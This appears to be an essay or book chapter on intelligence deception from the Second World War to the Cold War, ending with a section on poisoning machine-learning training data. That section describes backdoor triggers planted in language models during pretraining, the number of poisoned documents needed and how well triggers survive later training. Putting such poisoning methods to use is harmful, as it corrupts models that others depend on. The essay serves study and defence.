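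Historians disagree about whether Mars was a diversion. Zhukov said it was, though he had an obvious reason to describe a defeat that way. Antony Beevor, interviewed for *Tactics at Stalingrad*, agrees with him, citing how the high command divided ammunition between Mars and Uranus. The American historian David Glantz argues that Mars was a major offensive in its own right, and his *Counterpoint to Stalingrad*, published by Lost History, calls it Zhukov's greatest defeat. According to the designer's notes for John Tiller Software's *Rzhev ’42*, a wargame based on Glantz's research, Mars used substantially more troops than Uranus. A force that size is hard to reconcile with a mere diversion, though a large army with little ammunition might have had a secondary task.

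Resolving that dispute would not show whether there was a leak. Stalin could have meant Mars to succeed and still have allowed a warning, if he thought Uranus mattered more. The dates fit Sudoplatov's story, because on 6 November Foreign Armies East predicted that the main Soviet attack would fall on Army Group Centre. But that army group had been fighting off attacks all autumn, so the Germans could have made the same forecast without a message from Demyanov.

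The claim therefore depends heavily on Sudoplatov, whose memoirs West calls "deeply flawed and discredited". Fischer, in a review of *Lubyanka in the Days of the Battle for Moscow*, also calls Sudoplatov's account biased, but says that documents released by the Russian security service support and expand what he wrote about the defence of Moscow in 1941. Those documents come from the successor of the service that Sudoplatov was praising, and they concern a different operation. A German record that clearly traced the warning about Mars to Demyanov would be much better evidence. Without one, the leak is possible but unproved. The claim that it caused most of the losses is weaker still, since the Germans had held the salient for months and expected to be attacked there.

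### The Scherhorn group

The evidence is much stronger for Operation Berezino, which grew out of Monastery in the summer of 1944. The Germans knew that Bagration had left scattered groups of their soldiers behind the Soviet lines. The Soviets had captured Lieutenant Colonel Heinrich Scherhorn near Minsk with about 200 men. In August, Demyanov radioed the Germans that Scherhorn was leading a large force through the forests near the Berezina river and needed help.

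Some German intelligence officers suspected a radio game, but Reinhard Gehlen, who headed Foreign Armies East, wanted to support Scherhorn. The high command gave the rescue to Otto Skorzeny, its best-known commando leader. In September the first parachutists, sent partly to check the story, landed among men in worn German uniforms, some of them German communists. The parachutists met Scherhorn and were then arrested. The Soviets used the captured men's radio to tell Germany that they had arrived safely, as further evidence that the story was true.

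When the Germans asked detailed questions about officers in the group, the Soviets got the answers from the officers themselves, whom they held prisoner. An offer to fly out the wounded was more dangerous, because an aircrew that landed and left again could report what it had seen. According to one participant, the Soviets staged a night battle beside the airstrip and switched off the landing lights as the aircraft arrived. In Zimmer's account, an aircraft did land, but its propeller killed the German officer who jumped out to meet Scherhorn, so the crew flew home with the officer's body. The two accounts can't both describe the same night, but in both the Germans left without discovering the trick.

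Zimmer takes his figures for what the Germans sent from Robert Stephan, a former CIA counter-intelligence specialist:

- 39 flights;
- 13 radio sets;
- 225 containers of food, medicine, ammunition and money, including more than two million roubles;
- 25 agents and intelligence officers, all of whom the Soviets caught.

These deliveries also showed the Soviets that the deception was working. They were clearer evidence than a friendly radio message, because Germany was short of aircraft and fuel. In March 1945 Germany promoted Scherhorn to colonel and awarded him the Knight's Cross. German stations stayed in touch with him until the first days of May.

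Skorzeny described the rescue attempts in his memoirs, so the story does not rest on Soviet accounts alone. One of his teams landed in the wrong place, lost contact and walked back to the German lines. If it had reached the camp unseen, it might have exposed the operation. The gain was modest. The Soviets assigned 32 intelligence officers and more than 250 servicemen to the game, about 11 for every German they caught, and it drew 39 flights in nine months, roughly one a week.

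### The missing security checks in the Netherlands

German counter-intelligence played radio games too. Zimmer mentions one run from Warsaw that began in the summer of 1943, lasted almost a year and led to the capture of 52 teams of Soviet agents. Their most notorious success was against Britain, in the Netherlands. Flicke's *War Secrets in the Ether* (1953) has a chapter on it under its German name, North Pole.

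In March 1942 the Germans arrested Huub Lauwers, a radio operator sent by the Special Operations Executive (SOE), the British organisation for sabotage in occupied Europe. They made him keep transmitting. Lauwers agreed because he expected to warn London by leaving out his security check, a deliberate mistake that SOE had told him to put in every message. He left it out, but London carried on as usual and told him to expect another agent, whom the Germans met at the landing place. The Germans also took transmitters from newly captured operators and caught more than 50 agents, most of whom died in concentration camps.

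London ignored the missing checks partly because free agents also forgot them and bad reception garbled many messages. Suppose that 30 per cent of messages from free agents lacked a proper check, that every message from a captured agent lacked one, and that London initially put the chance of capture at 5 per cent. One missing check should raise that chance to only about 15 per cent, so it was reasonable not to abandon an agent after a single message. Three in a row should raise it to about 66 per cent. Lauwers's messages repeatedly lacked the check, but if London excused each omission separately, it never considered them together as evidence of capture.

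The calculation treats each omission as an independent slip. An agent who had never learned the procedure would leave the check out every time, and London could have believed this of Lauwers. It could have tested this by asking him a question that he would answer in a particular way only if he were free.

Leo Marks, who ran SOE's codes, recalled becoming suspicious for a different reason. Agents working in fear and bad light often made enciphering mistakes, which left some of their messages unreadable in London, but his staff could decipher every message from the Dutch agents. In August 1943 two captured agents escaped from prison and reached Switzerland, where they reported what had happened. The Germans ended the game themselves on 1 April 1944 with a mocking message to London in plain language.

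## Cold War practice and the first theories of deception, 1945 to 2003

In January 1954 George Blake, an MI6 officer secretly working for the KGB, the Soviet security service, gave his controllers a carbon copy of minutes he had taken in London. They described a plan to dig a tunnel from West Berlin into the Soviet sector and tap the underground cables that carried Soviet military messages. The KGB therefore knew about the planned tap more than a year before it was in place. Deceivers rarely get so much notice, but the KGB apparently never used the cables to send false information.

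### Why the KGB let the Berlin Tunnel run

The British began tapping the cables in May 1955, at the end of a 1,476-foot tunnel. Soviet and East German repairmen found the taps in April 1956. The CIA's *The Berlin Tunnel Operation 1952-1956* (1968), an internal history, records that staff in London fully transcribed 368,000 Soviet telephone conversations, and that processing the backlog took until September 1958. It also says that the CIA had no evidence that the Soviets had tried to pass false material over the cables.

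The lack of evidence of deception is only weak support for the traffic being genuine, since a good deception would leave none. The volume of traffic is a better argument. The transcribed Soviet conversations alone average more than 1,000 a day over the operation, so inventing even one in a hundred would have meant writing ten convincing scripts a day. But the Soviets could still have planted a few false conversations in important places. Joseph Evans, a CIA officer who worked on the material, said that independent sources had confirmed parts of it, but that shows only that those parts were true.

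The best evidence about motive comes from Blake's KGB case officer, Sergei Kondrashev. *The Soviet Rationale of Foregoing Disinformation*, a West Point student paper by Pachesny, quotes him as saying that a deception would have involved too many people and put Blake at risk. Soviet officers were using the cables for their real work, so the KGB would have had to tell many of them the secret or mislead them too. It did not even tell its own chief in the area until more than a year after Blake's warning. The KGB had also recently lost most of the use of its Cambridge spies, two of whom had fled to Moscow in 1951, and Blake was just starting his career as an agent.

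The KGB may have underestimated the damage its silence would do. According to the NSA's *The Berlin Tunnel*, Blake apparently did not know that the Americans could exploit a flaw in Soviet teleprinters to read enciphered messages. The Soviets became more careful on the telephone but changed nothing about the teleprinters, which supplied the best intelligence. Frank Rowlett, a senior American codebreaker, disputed this account, telling a later group of authors, including Kondrashev, that the supposed breakthrough had played no part in processing the tunnel's telegraph traffic. Pachesny could find no record of the interview and left the question open.

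It is also uncertain whether the repairmen found the taps by chance. CIA investigators, who did not yet know about Blake, concluded in August 1956 that heavy rain had flooded old cables and led the repairmen to the taps. The CIA's later account, *Berlin Tunnel*, puts "accidentally discovered" in quotation marks. The cables did fail, but the KGB may have been waiting for an excuse to find the taps that would not point to Blake. He went on spying until 1961. The CIA's internal history wrongly dates his exposure to 1956, which would hide most of what the KGB gained by protecting him.

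### Egypt's alerts before October 1973

Egypt's preparations for war with Israel in 1973 are the clearest case of conditioning, in which a deceiver repeats a harmless pattern until the collector ignores it. Israel held the east bank of the Suez Canal with a small force and relied on calling up reservists if war threatened. In the first nine months of 1973 Egypt called up its own reservists about 20 times and sent them home. It also held exercises near the canal. That spring the Israeli chief of staff, David Elazar, ordered a partial mobilisation, although Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought war unlikely. When no attack came, Zeira appeared to have been right, and the next mobilisation became harder to justify.

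On 1 October Egypt started another exercise. It announced that some reservists would soon go home, and it let officers apply for leave to make the pilgrimage to Mecca. Egyptian soldiers swam and fished in the canal. An Israeli intelligence lieutenant, Binyamin Siman-Tov, wrote that the exercise might be hiding preparations for an attack, but his superior did not pass the report on. Egypt and Syria attacked on the afternoon of 6 October. Israel's leaders had received a firm warning only early that morning.

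The conditioning gave Israel reason to take each new alert less seriously, but 20 false alarms did not justify failing to mobilise. With the estimate used earlier for agents, which adds one imaginary case of each kind, 20 alerts without an attack put the chance of an attack after the next one at 1 in 22, or about 4.5 per cent. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, wrote in his memoirs that Moshe Dayan, the Israeli defence minister, had put the cost of each needless mobilisation at $10 million. At that cost, Israel should have mobilised if a surprise attack would do more than $220 million of damage. The war killed more than 2,500 Israelis and cost far more than $220 million.

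Zeira's staff thought an attack was much less likely than 1 in 22, because they believed Egypt would not fight until it had aircraft or missiles that could threaten targets deep inside Israel. The exercises gave them an innocent explanation for whatever they saw across the canal. But the exercises did not explain why the Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out of Egypt on 4 October, which it had not done during the earlier alerts. A person or a trained model that simply counted alerts would miss that difference.

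Sadat claimed that he had never meant to attack in the spring and had staged the crisis as part of his deception plan. Some historians think he did mean to attack and postponed the war, which would have given him a motive to present the delay as deliberate deception. If they are right, some of the conditioning was accidental, though it would have affected the Israelis in the same way.

### Flawed technology for Soviet spies

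The Farewell affair applied deception to stolen technology. In 1970 the KGB created Directorate T to obtain Western technology, and its officers abroad, known as Line X, bought or stole what Soviet industry asked for. Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB engineer in Moscow who evaluated what they obtained, began passing documents in 1981 to French counter-intelligence, which code-named him Farewell. His documents included the requests that Line X had not yet met. President François Mitterrand told Ronald Reagan about Vetrov that July.

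In January 1982 Gus Weiss, an economist on the White House's National Security Council staff, proposed that the CIA supply some of the missing items itself, altered to seem genuine on arrival and fail later. Weiss wrote in *The Farewell Dossier*, an article in a CIA journal, that altered computer chips went into Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. The Pentagon added misleading information about stealth aircraft and space defence.

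MI5 had used German questions to work out what the enemy wanted to know, and the CIA used Soviet requests in the same way. The CIA could also expect the Soviets to use whatever it supplied, because a factory that has asked for a chip will install it. Weiss argued that the operation would succeed even if the Soviets discovered it, since they would then distrust everything Line X had stolen. If a flawed chip does 50 times as much damage as a good one saves, and nobody can tell them apart, a supply in which 2 per cent are flawed is worthless, because the expected damage is 0.02 × 50 = 1, slightly more than the 0.98 that the good chips save. If an inexpensive test can find the flawed chips, the threat largely disappears.

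Weiss's account is good evidence that the programme existed, but he devised the programme himself and cites no Soviet record of the damage. He wrote that the Soviets never detected it, but Oleson (2024), in *Farewell Dossier*, reports that the CIA traitor Aldrich Ames told them the Americans might be feeding them false data about the space shuttle. Vetrov's documents did more certain harm by leading Western governments to expel or expose about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources.

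The best-known part of the story is much more doubtful. In 2004 Thomas Reed, who had worked with Weiss at the White House, published a memoir claiming that the CIA had planted a hidden fault in pipeline software that the KGB stole from a Canadian company. He said the fault raised the pressure in a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982 and caused an enormous explosion, which American satellites detected. William Safire, a columnist who had known Weiss in the Nixon administration, told the story that February in a column carried by the Taipei Times (2004). Weiss's earlier account mentions turbines on a pipeline but no explosion.

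Unredacted's *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013), a blog post about freedom-of-information requests, found no government document on the explosion and relied largely on Reed. Oleson tells the story as fact but acknowledges in his notes that proposed dates range from April to the end of October 1982. He also quotes the scholar Thomas Rid, who found no press reports from that year to confirm it and thought the evidence too weak to consider the case proven.

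The earlier dates, April and June, are hard to reconcile with the rest of the story. Weiss made his proposal in January, and by Oleson's account the shipments began within a few months. Reed said that the software then ran normally for four or five months, which would make an explosion in October possible. The sabotage programme is well supported, but the explosion will remain in doubt until a document from either government turns up.

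### Whaley and the deception maxims

American researchers began looking for general rules of deception in the late 1960s. In 1969 Barton Whaley, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, completed a study of well over a hundred battles and campaigns since 1914. He recorded whether the attacker used deception and whether the attack surprised the defender. Most of the surprises involved deception, and attackers who used more kinds of deception generally achieved greater surprise. Whaley concluded that a deceiver nearly always succeeds, even against a victim experienced in deception.

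He thought this was because secrecy alone can't hide a large operation. Some signs of it always get out, but a deceiver can give them a false meaning or suggest a second objective that fits them equally well. Deception and surprise went together in his figures, but the figures don't measure how much of the surprise the deception caused, because a commander with the time and staff to plan a deception has probably prepared the rest of the attack carefully too.

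*Deception Maxims: Fact and Folklore* (1980), a study sponsored by the CIA's research office, drew ten rules from Whaley's cases and from psychology and game theory. The best known, Magruder's principle, is that it is easier to strengthen a belief the enemy already has than to change it. It is named after John Magruder, a Confederate general who in 1862 marched the same soldiers round and round to reinforce a cautious Union commander's belief that he faced a large army.

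The principle follows from how evidence changes odds. Suppose a deceiver needs the collector to be 90 per cent sure of something, which is odds of 9 to 1. If the collector starts at 80 per cent, or 4 to 1, the false evidence has to multiply the odds by 2.25. If the collector starts at 20 per cent, or 1 to 4, the evidence has to multiply them by 36, a factor 16 times as large.

The principle assumes the deceiver knows what the enemy believes, which usually requires decrypts or some other feedback. It also makes success hard to measure, because an enemy who already held the belief might have acted on it anyway, as Hitler might have in Norway.

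Several of the other rules match cases from the war, though some of the matches are imperfect.

| Rule | A case that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Deception is harder when the enemy has more channels to check, and easier when the deceiver controls more of them | The Germans had accurate radio bearings on some V-1s but believed the agents instead |
| People miss a change that comes gradually | In early 1942 the Germans slowly increased their jamming of British coastal radar, so that operators were used to it by the time German warships sailed up the Channel |
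| The enemy should have to work for false evidence | Soviet operators encoded some messages badly on purpose in 1944 |
| A deception can harm the deceiver's own side | Soviet military newspapers misled their own readers before the Stalingrad offensive |

### Confusing an enemy or misleading him

Some deceptions leave the enemy unsure what to believe, while others make him confident of something false. This distinction is the basis of the theory in *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980), another CIA-sponsored report. An unsure enemy may delay, or spread his forces over every place he thinks is threatened, while a misled one concentrates them in the wrong place. Whaley had described the ultimate goal as an enemy who is "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong".

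Hamilton (1986), in *Deception in Soviet Military Doctrine and Operations*, a thesis by a former US Air Force deception officer, takes from the same work a distinction between lying and deceiving. Someone who tells a false story that nobody believes has lied but has not deceived anyone. Whether a deception has succeeded therefore depends on what the enemy believes, which nobody can tell from the messages alone.

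Misleading the enemy achieves more than confusing him, but it is riskier. Suppose a defender has ten divisions and two places to guard, and the attacker means to land at the first. If the defender is merely confused, he puts five divisions at each. If he believes a lie that the attack will come at the second place, he sends nine divisions there and leaves one at the first. But if he sees through the lie, he knows where the real attack will come and puts nine divisions there. If *p* is the chance that he believes the lie, the attacker should expect to face *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 9 = 9 − 8*p* divisions, which is fewer than five only if *p* is above one half.

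When a defender has more places to guard, an exposed lie reveals less, because the defender still has to choose among the remaining places. In practice, one deception may both leave an enemy uncertain and convince it of something false. Fortitude may have first helped keep the Germans unsure where the Allies would land and then convinced them that a second landing was coming.

### Why discredited evidence keeps its influence

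An analyst who learns that a trusted source was under enemy control should go back to what he thought before the source reported. Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer who contributed to the same 1980 report, argued in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) that people seldom do this fully. When they accept a report, they think of reasons why it should be true, and those reasons still seem convincing after the report is discredited.

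His main evidence was an experiment that the psychologists Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard published in 1975. They asked students to distinguish real suicide notes from invented ones, and gave them high or low scores at random. Then they admitted that the scores were fictitious. Students with high scores still rated their own ability higher than students with low scores rated theirs.

The earlier example of the British division shows how this could affect an analyst. He starts with a 20 per cent belief that the division has moved, and a report from a trusted agent raises this to 83 per cent. He then sees a photograph of lorries near the port. The lorries would be there whether or not the division had moved, so the photograph should not change his estimate. But because he believes the agent, he assumes the lorries are the division's transport and treats the photograph as twice as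 likely if the division has moved. When he learns that the enemy controls the agent, he discards the report but keeps his reading of the photograph. This doubles his original odds from 1 to 4 to 1 to 2, a belief of 33 per cent.

An analyst who recorded why he had interpreted each item as he did could correct the mistake. Heuer's argument assumes that professional analysts with files and colleagues behave much like students judging their own talents. The experiment does not test this assumption. Intelligence services also have more reason to cling to a bad source if somebody's career depends on it, as in the Abwehr.

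### When to use a trusted source

A deceiver who has spent years building up an agent must decide when to risk him on a lie. Robert Axelrod, a political scientist, worked out a rule for this in *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979). In his model, the deceiver can use the agent now or save him for a more important occasion, but may lose him in the meantime. The deceiver should wait until the stakes exceed a certain threshold, even if that means forgoing many smaller opportunities.

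Suppose that using an agent reveals him, so he can tell only one important lie. Each month there is a 10 per cent chance of an opportunity worth 20 points, and otherwise there is only one worth 1 point. An unused agent has a 90 per cent chance of surviving to the next month. If the deceiver waits for the large opportunity, the agent's value at the start of a month, *V*, is:

*V* = 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 0.9 × *V*

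The first term is the chance of a large opportunity this month multiplied by its value. The second is the chance that no large opportunity comes and the agent survives, multiplied by *V* because the deceiver is then in the same position as before. Solving the equation gives *V* = 2 ÷ 0.19, or about 10.5 points. Using the agent at the first opportunity of any size would yield an average of 2.9 points.

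Waiting is the better policy, even though the chance that a large opportunity comes before the agent is lost is only 0.1 ÷ 0.19, or about 53 per cent. The deceiver therefore loses the agent unused almost half the time, and an observer who saw only one of those losses might conclude that the deceiver had been too cautious. But if the agent's monthly chance of survival were below about 34 per cent, the deceiver would do better to take the first opportunity that came.

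The KGB's protection of Blake fits the rule, since the agency expected years of service from him and thought the tunnel would do it little harm. GARBO does not fit the simple version, because the Germans went on trusting him after his most important lie. Axelrod's model can allow for an asset that survives being used, which lowers the threshold for using it. The model also assumes that the deceiver can recognise a large opportunity when it comes and knows roughly how often to expect one. For a collector, this means that a source may have been accurate for years because nothing important enough to lie about had come up.

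### Lying to an enemy who expects lies

In a game between two perfectly rational opponents, a player would ignore any message he knew might be false. If a message reliably drew defenders away from a beach, the attacker would send it before landing there, so the defenders would learn to ignore it. The economist Vincent Crawford explained how lying could still work in *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (2003), with Fortitude as his main example.

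In Crawford's model, some players follow simple habits. Some senders always tell the truth, and others always lie. Some receivers believe what they hear, and others assume the opposite. The remaining players are fully rational and know how common each habit is, but they can't tell which kind of opponent they are facing.

A simplified version has two equally good landing places, and the defender can guard only one. Without a message from the attacker, the defender guesses, and the attacker finds the beach undefended half the time. Suppose that 60 per cent of defenders believe messages, 20 per cent assume the opposite and 20 per cent are rational. If half of all senders tell the truth, a rational defender learns nothing from the message and still guesses. The attacker then finds the beach undefended with probability 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7 if he lies and 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3 if he tells the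 truth.

The attacker's lie works on defenders who believe it and does not harm rational ones. Defenders need to know more than that the enemy lies, because a defender who always assumes the opposite of what the enemy says will lose to an attacker who tells the truth. Stalin made that mistake about the warnings he received in June 1941.

In Crawford's own version, the two landing places differ in value, which makes the calculation harder. The model also assumes that the message is free to send, certain to arrive and sent only once, by someone with no history of telling the truth. None of this was true of GARBO. The model explains how a lie can succeed at all, but the earlier calculation of trust better explains why the Germans believed him.

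### The failures nobody recorded

The main objection to this literature is that successful deceptions were easier to find than failed ones. A general who fools the enemy writes about it in his memoirs, but a false radio network that nobody intercepted leaves only a few orders in a file. An enemy who sees through a lie also has good reason to keep quiet and exploit it. Hamilton noted that secrecy and poor records leave fewer cases to study in deception than in other parts of warfare.

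Uneven record-keeping can make deception look much more successful than it is. Suppose armies attempt 200 deceptions and half of them succeed. If historians find out about 80 per cent of the successes and 20 per cent of the failures, they will count 80 successes and 20 failures, which gives a success rate of 80 per cent instead of the true 50.

Magruder's principle is also hard to test, because researchers usually judge what the victim believed after they know whether the deception worked. Once they know an enemy fell for a lie, they can easily find earlier signs that he was inclined to believe it. A fair test would need a record of his beliefs from before the deception began, such as the German estimates of Allied divisions in January 1944. It would also need failed deceptions to be documented as fully as successful ones.

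Axelrod and Crawford derived their results mathematically, so the failures missing from case collections don't invalidate them. But anyone applying the results has to estimate how long agents survive or how many commanders believe what they hear, and estimates based on the recorded cases will probably be too high.

Files are a better guide when a service recorded its attempts as it made them. Masterman based his account on such files, and it includes failures such as the dummy ammunition dump that no bomber attacked and the agents in whom the Germans lost interest. But Britain controlled German spies and read German ciphers. Few other deceivers have had either advantage, so even a complete British record would probably overstate other deceivers' chances of success.

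## From deceiving analysts to poisoning training data, 2004 to 2026

The deceptions of the Second World War and the Cold War all had to fool a person. By the early 2000s, software was doing some of the sorting that clerks and analysts had once done. In 2004, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues pointed out in *Adversarial Classification* that nearly all designers of such software assumed that the people producing the data ignored the program. But spammers, fraudsters and people under surveillance change what they send to evade it.

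That work concerned slipping past a finished program, but researchers soon showed that an opponent could also interfere while a program was still learning. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, the first known case came in 2006. Researchers planted false patterns in suspicious-looking network traffic, and a program that wrote rules for spotting computer worms learned the wrong ones. In 2008 another team filled spam emails with words that are common in legitimate mail. A filter trained on those emails then blocked legitimate mail too, which made it nearly useless. Both teams knew exactly how the program worked and what data it had learned from, knowledge that a deceiver facing a foreign intelligence service would lack.

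NIST also describes a way to poison the software that detects attacks on industrial plants. Engineers often retrain this software on recent data because a plant's readings drift over the years. During retraining, an attacker can imitate the signals of a corrupted sensor so that the software later treats a real attack as normal. Egypt's repeated exercises had a similar effect on Israeli intelligence in 1973.

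### What counts as data poisoning

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, represents the poisoned training set as *D*′ = *D* ∪ *D*ₚ, where *D* is the set of genuine examples and *D*ₚ is the set the deceiver has planted. The collector trains a model to make as few errors as possible on all of *D*′, usually without knowing that *D*ₚ exists. The deceiver instead judges his work by what the trained model later does in the cases that matter to him.

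Planning is difficult because the deceiver has to predict, for each set of examples he might plant, which model the collector would end up with and how it would behave. He can calculate this only if he knows the collector's data and methods. Otherwise he has to build his own model and hope that the collector's resembles it.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, express the same idea in terms of shares. If a fraction *ε* of the training data is planted, the collector minimises

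*L* = (1 − *ε*) × *L*(genuine) + *ε* × *L*(planted)

where each *L* on the right is the model's average error on that kind of example. In the earlier example of urgent radio traffic from a port, where ships sailed after 80 per cent of the real bursts, the best single forecast is 0.8 × (1 − *ε*) if the collector measures error as the square of the difference between forecast and outcome. It falls to 50 per cent when *ε* is 0.375, or 60 staged bursts for every 100 real ones, as before. The collector's software has made no mistake, since this is the best fit to the data it received.

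Researchers distinguish three kinds of poisoning by what the deceiver wants. The table sets them beside evasion, which leaves the training data alone.

| Attack | What happens | Example with a model that forecasts sailings |
|---|---|---|
| General degradation | The model becomes worse at everything | Its forecasts are too unreliable to use |
| Targeted error | The model fails on chosen cases and otherwise works normally | It misses the sailings of one squadron |
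| Hidden trigger, or backdoor | The model fails only when an input contains a signal the deceiver planted | It forecasts "no sailing" whenever a certain call sign appears |
| Evasion | The deceiver disguises an input to a finished model | The port spreads its urgent messages over three days, so the model detects no burst |

Poisoning that causes general degradation resembles deception that confuses an enemy, while the other two kinds resemble deception that misleads him. According to NIST, ordinary accuracy checks usually reveal general degradation. A model with a hidden trigger can pass the same checks because the people running them don't know the trigger.

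A deceiver who uses a hidden trigger has to plant it in the training data and later put it into an input. This is a serious obstacle for most attackers, but a smaller one for somebody whose radio messages the collector both trains on and monitors.

A deceiver who poisons training data often controls the examples but not their labels. NIST's example is a security company that accepts suspicious files from the public and uses antivirus software to label them as malicious or benign. A deceiver who sends false radio traffic is in the same position, because the collector's own staff decide what the traffic means.

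### Evasion mistaken for poisoning

Military writers easily confuse poisoning with evasion. A 2022 article on data poisoning in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute, opens with a genuine example, a hidden trigger studied by researchers at Texas A&M University. If somebody added a faint pattern to the pictures of stop signs used to train a self-driving car, the car would then brake for a speed-limit sign that carried the pattern.

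In both of the article's examples of poisoning outside the laboratory, people fooled a finished model without touching its training data. Google's software took a turtle for a rifle, and a Chinese firm steered a Tesla towards oncoming traffic. NIST gives misleading lane markings as an example of evasion, not poisoning.

The confusion matters because the two problems need different defences. The article advises the armed forces to obtain training data only from trusted sources and not to share it between projects, which is sensible against poisoning but would not have helped in the turtle or Tesla cases. Counting those cases as poisoning also makes successful poisoning look more common than the evidence shows.

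### How many planted documents are enough

Researchers used to describe poisoning as a share of the training data, and typically assumed that an attacker controlled about 0.1 per cent. For a large language model, that is an enormous amount of text. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether an attacker needs that much. For their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The larger models received proportionately more text.

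The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data. Each document contained ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The researchers wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. Under the old assumption that an attack must poison 0.1 per cent of the data, it would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

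The urgent-traffic example suggests one reason why the share might not matter. In that example, staged bursts are counted together with real ones, so if the collector had 10,000 real bursts on file, the deceiver would have to stage 6,000 more to lower the forecast to 50 per cent. But suppose every staged burst contains a call sign that appears nowhere else. A model that counts those bursts separately will forecast no sailing after them, however many ordinary bursts are in its data. Language models do not simply count cases, and Souly and colleagues suggest a different reason, which is that larger models receive more clean text but also need fewer examples to learn something.

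The team found the same pattern in two smaller sets of experiments. In one, the trigger made a partly trained model switch from English to German. In the other, the researchers trained finished models further so that the trigger made them answer harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

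These behaviours are of limited use to a deceiver, because an analyst whose software starts producing gibberish knows something is wrong. A good deception gives him a believable wrong answer. The team also did not test whether triggers planted in early training would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. More training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching trigger.

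Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour, where the trigger made a model take a harmful action on a computer. They planted it in early training, and it survived all the clean training that followed. The effect was stronger in larger models, up to 4 billion parameters, the largest size tested, and the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. But 2,500 planted documents, ten times the number that had sufficed in 2025, produced only a weak effect in a single run. The number of documents a deceiver needs therefore varies with the behaviour.

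A planted opinion seems less durable than a planted trigger. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, then preferred the favoured company in 71.5 per cent of tests, compared with 52.5 per cent for a clean model. Most of this gap disappeared after both models were trained to follow instructions, when the figures were 54.0 and 51.3 per cent.

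The smallest model kept more of the bias, whereas Hu and colleagues found the reverse for triggers. Clean training may correct a general opinion but leave a trigger intact because the trigger never appears in the clean data. Neither team tested this explanation, and their models and later training differed in other ways.

General degradation does depend on the share of planted data. In the urgent-traffic example, staged bursts make the forecast for real ones too low by 0.8*ε*, which adds 0.64*ε*² to the average squared error. Doubling the share of staged bursts therefore quadruples the harm. Halder and colleagues prove that harm also grows with the square of *ε* in a wide class of smooth models when *ε* is small. In the language models they trained, it grew as a different power of *ε*, which changed with the model's size and the length of its training. A deceiver who wants to make a large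 model worse at everything must therefore supply false data in proportion to the size of its training set, and cannot rely on 250 documents.

### From an intercept to a training example

Souly's team and Hu's team put their false documents straight into the training data, which a deceiver using a monitored channel cannot do. Graf and colleagues estimated how much is lost when false text is planted in web page comments. About 3.4 per cent of pages had comments, 71.9 per cent of planted comments survived when software extracted the text, and 5.5 per cent of those got through the filters that remove poor material. Multiplying the three gives 0.13 per cent, so somebody who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the training data would have to try about 190,000 pages.

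Intelligence services publish little about how they turn intercepts into training data, but the steps are probably similar. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens to 1,000 false radio messages.

| Step | How a false message can drop out | Messages left |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | No station hears it | 600 |
| Transcription or translation | Nobody can decipher it, or the text is too garbled to use | 300 |
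| Selection | Staff remove duplicates and routine messages | 30 |
| Labelling | An analyst recognises it as false | 24 |
| Training | A check rejects it because it does not fit the other examples | 20 |

At this rate, the deceiver would have to send 12,500 messages to get 250 into the training data. The American battalion that transmitted for Fortitude sent about 230 false messages a day, so it would have needed about 54 days. This is only a rough guide to the scale of the task, because the figure of 250 comes from long documents that taught a model to produce gibberish, and nobody has published a comparable figure for radio messages.

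A false message can also change before it reaches its target. A translator may replace an odd phrase with a normal one, which makes the message harmless if that phrase was the trigger. Similarly, Graf and colleagues found that when software rewrote web text before training, it removed gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the planted claims survived. A false statement that makes sense is therefore more likely to get through than a strange string of characters.

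After selection, somebody has to decide what the message means. Breaking Defense's *Big Bad Data*, a report on a November 2018 conference, explains that people generally have to label the data. If the deceiver has fooled those people, they will apply the false label he wants.

If the German radio service had been training a model in May 1944, an analyst who believed Patton's invented army group was real would have labelled the traffic from Kent "army preparing to attack the Pas de Calais". The model would have learned from such examples to classify scripted exercises and recorded messages as the traffic of a real army. It could then have made the same mistake with the next invented army, even if the analyst had grown suspicious by then.

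If the Germans had waited until the autumn to label the messages, they could have known that no such attack had come and labelled the same traffic "deception", which would have helped the model recognise false armies. The six messages in the table that the analysts recognise as false could also help the model do this, if the collector keeps them. A false label helps the deceiver most when the collector labels messages quickly and does not go back to check them.

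Checks on the training data may miss false examples. One method, which NIST traces to the 2008 work on spam, leaves out any example that lowers the model's accuracy. But the collector has to measure accuracy against other labelled messages, and if the same deceived analysts labelled those, a false example may appear to improve accuracy.

The errors can also build up after the model goes into use. Deborah Frincke, then the NSA's research director, told the 2018 conference that the agency let its analysts mark a system's findings right or wrong so that the system would improve. It will improve if the analysts are usually right. But if the model reports an invented division and an analyst who believes the division exists confirms the report, the confirmation becomes another training example. The report and the confirmation then seem to support each other, although both are based on the same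 false traffic.

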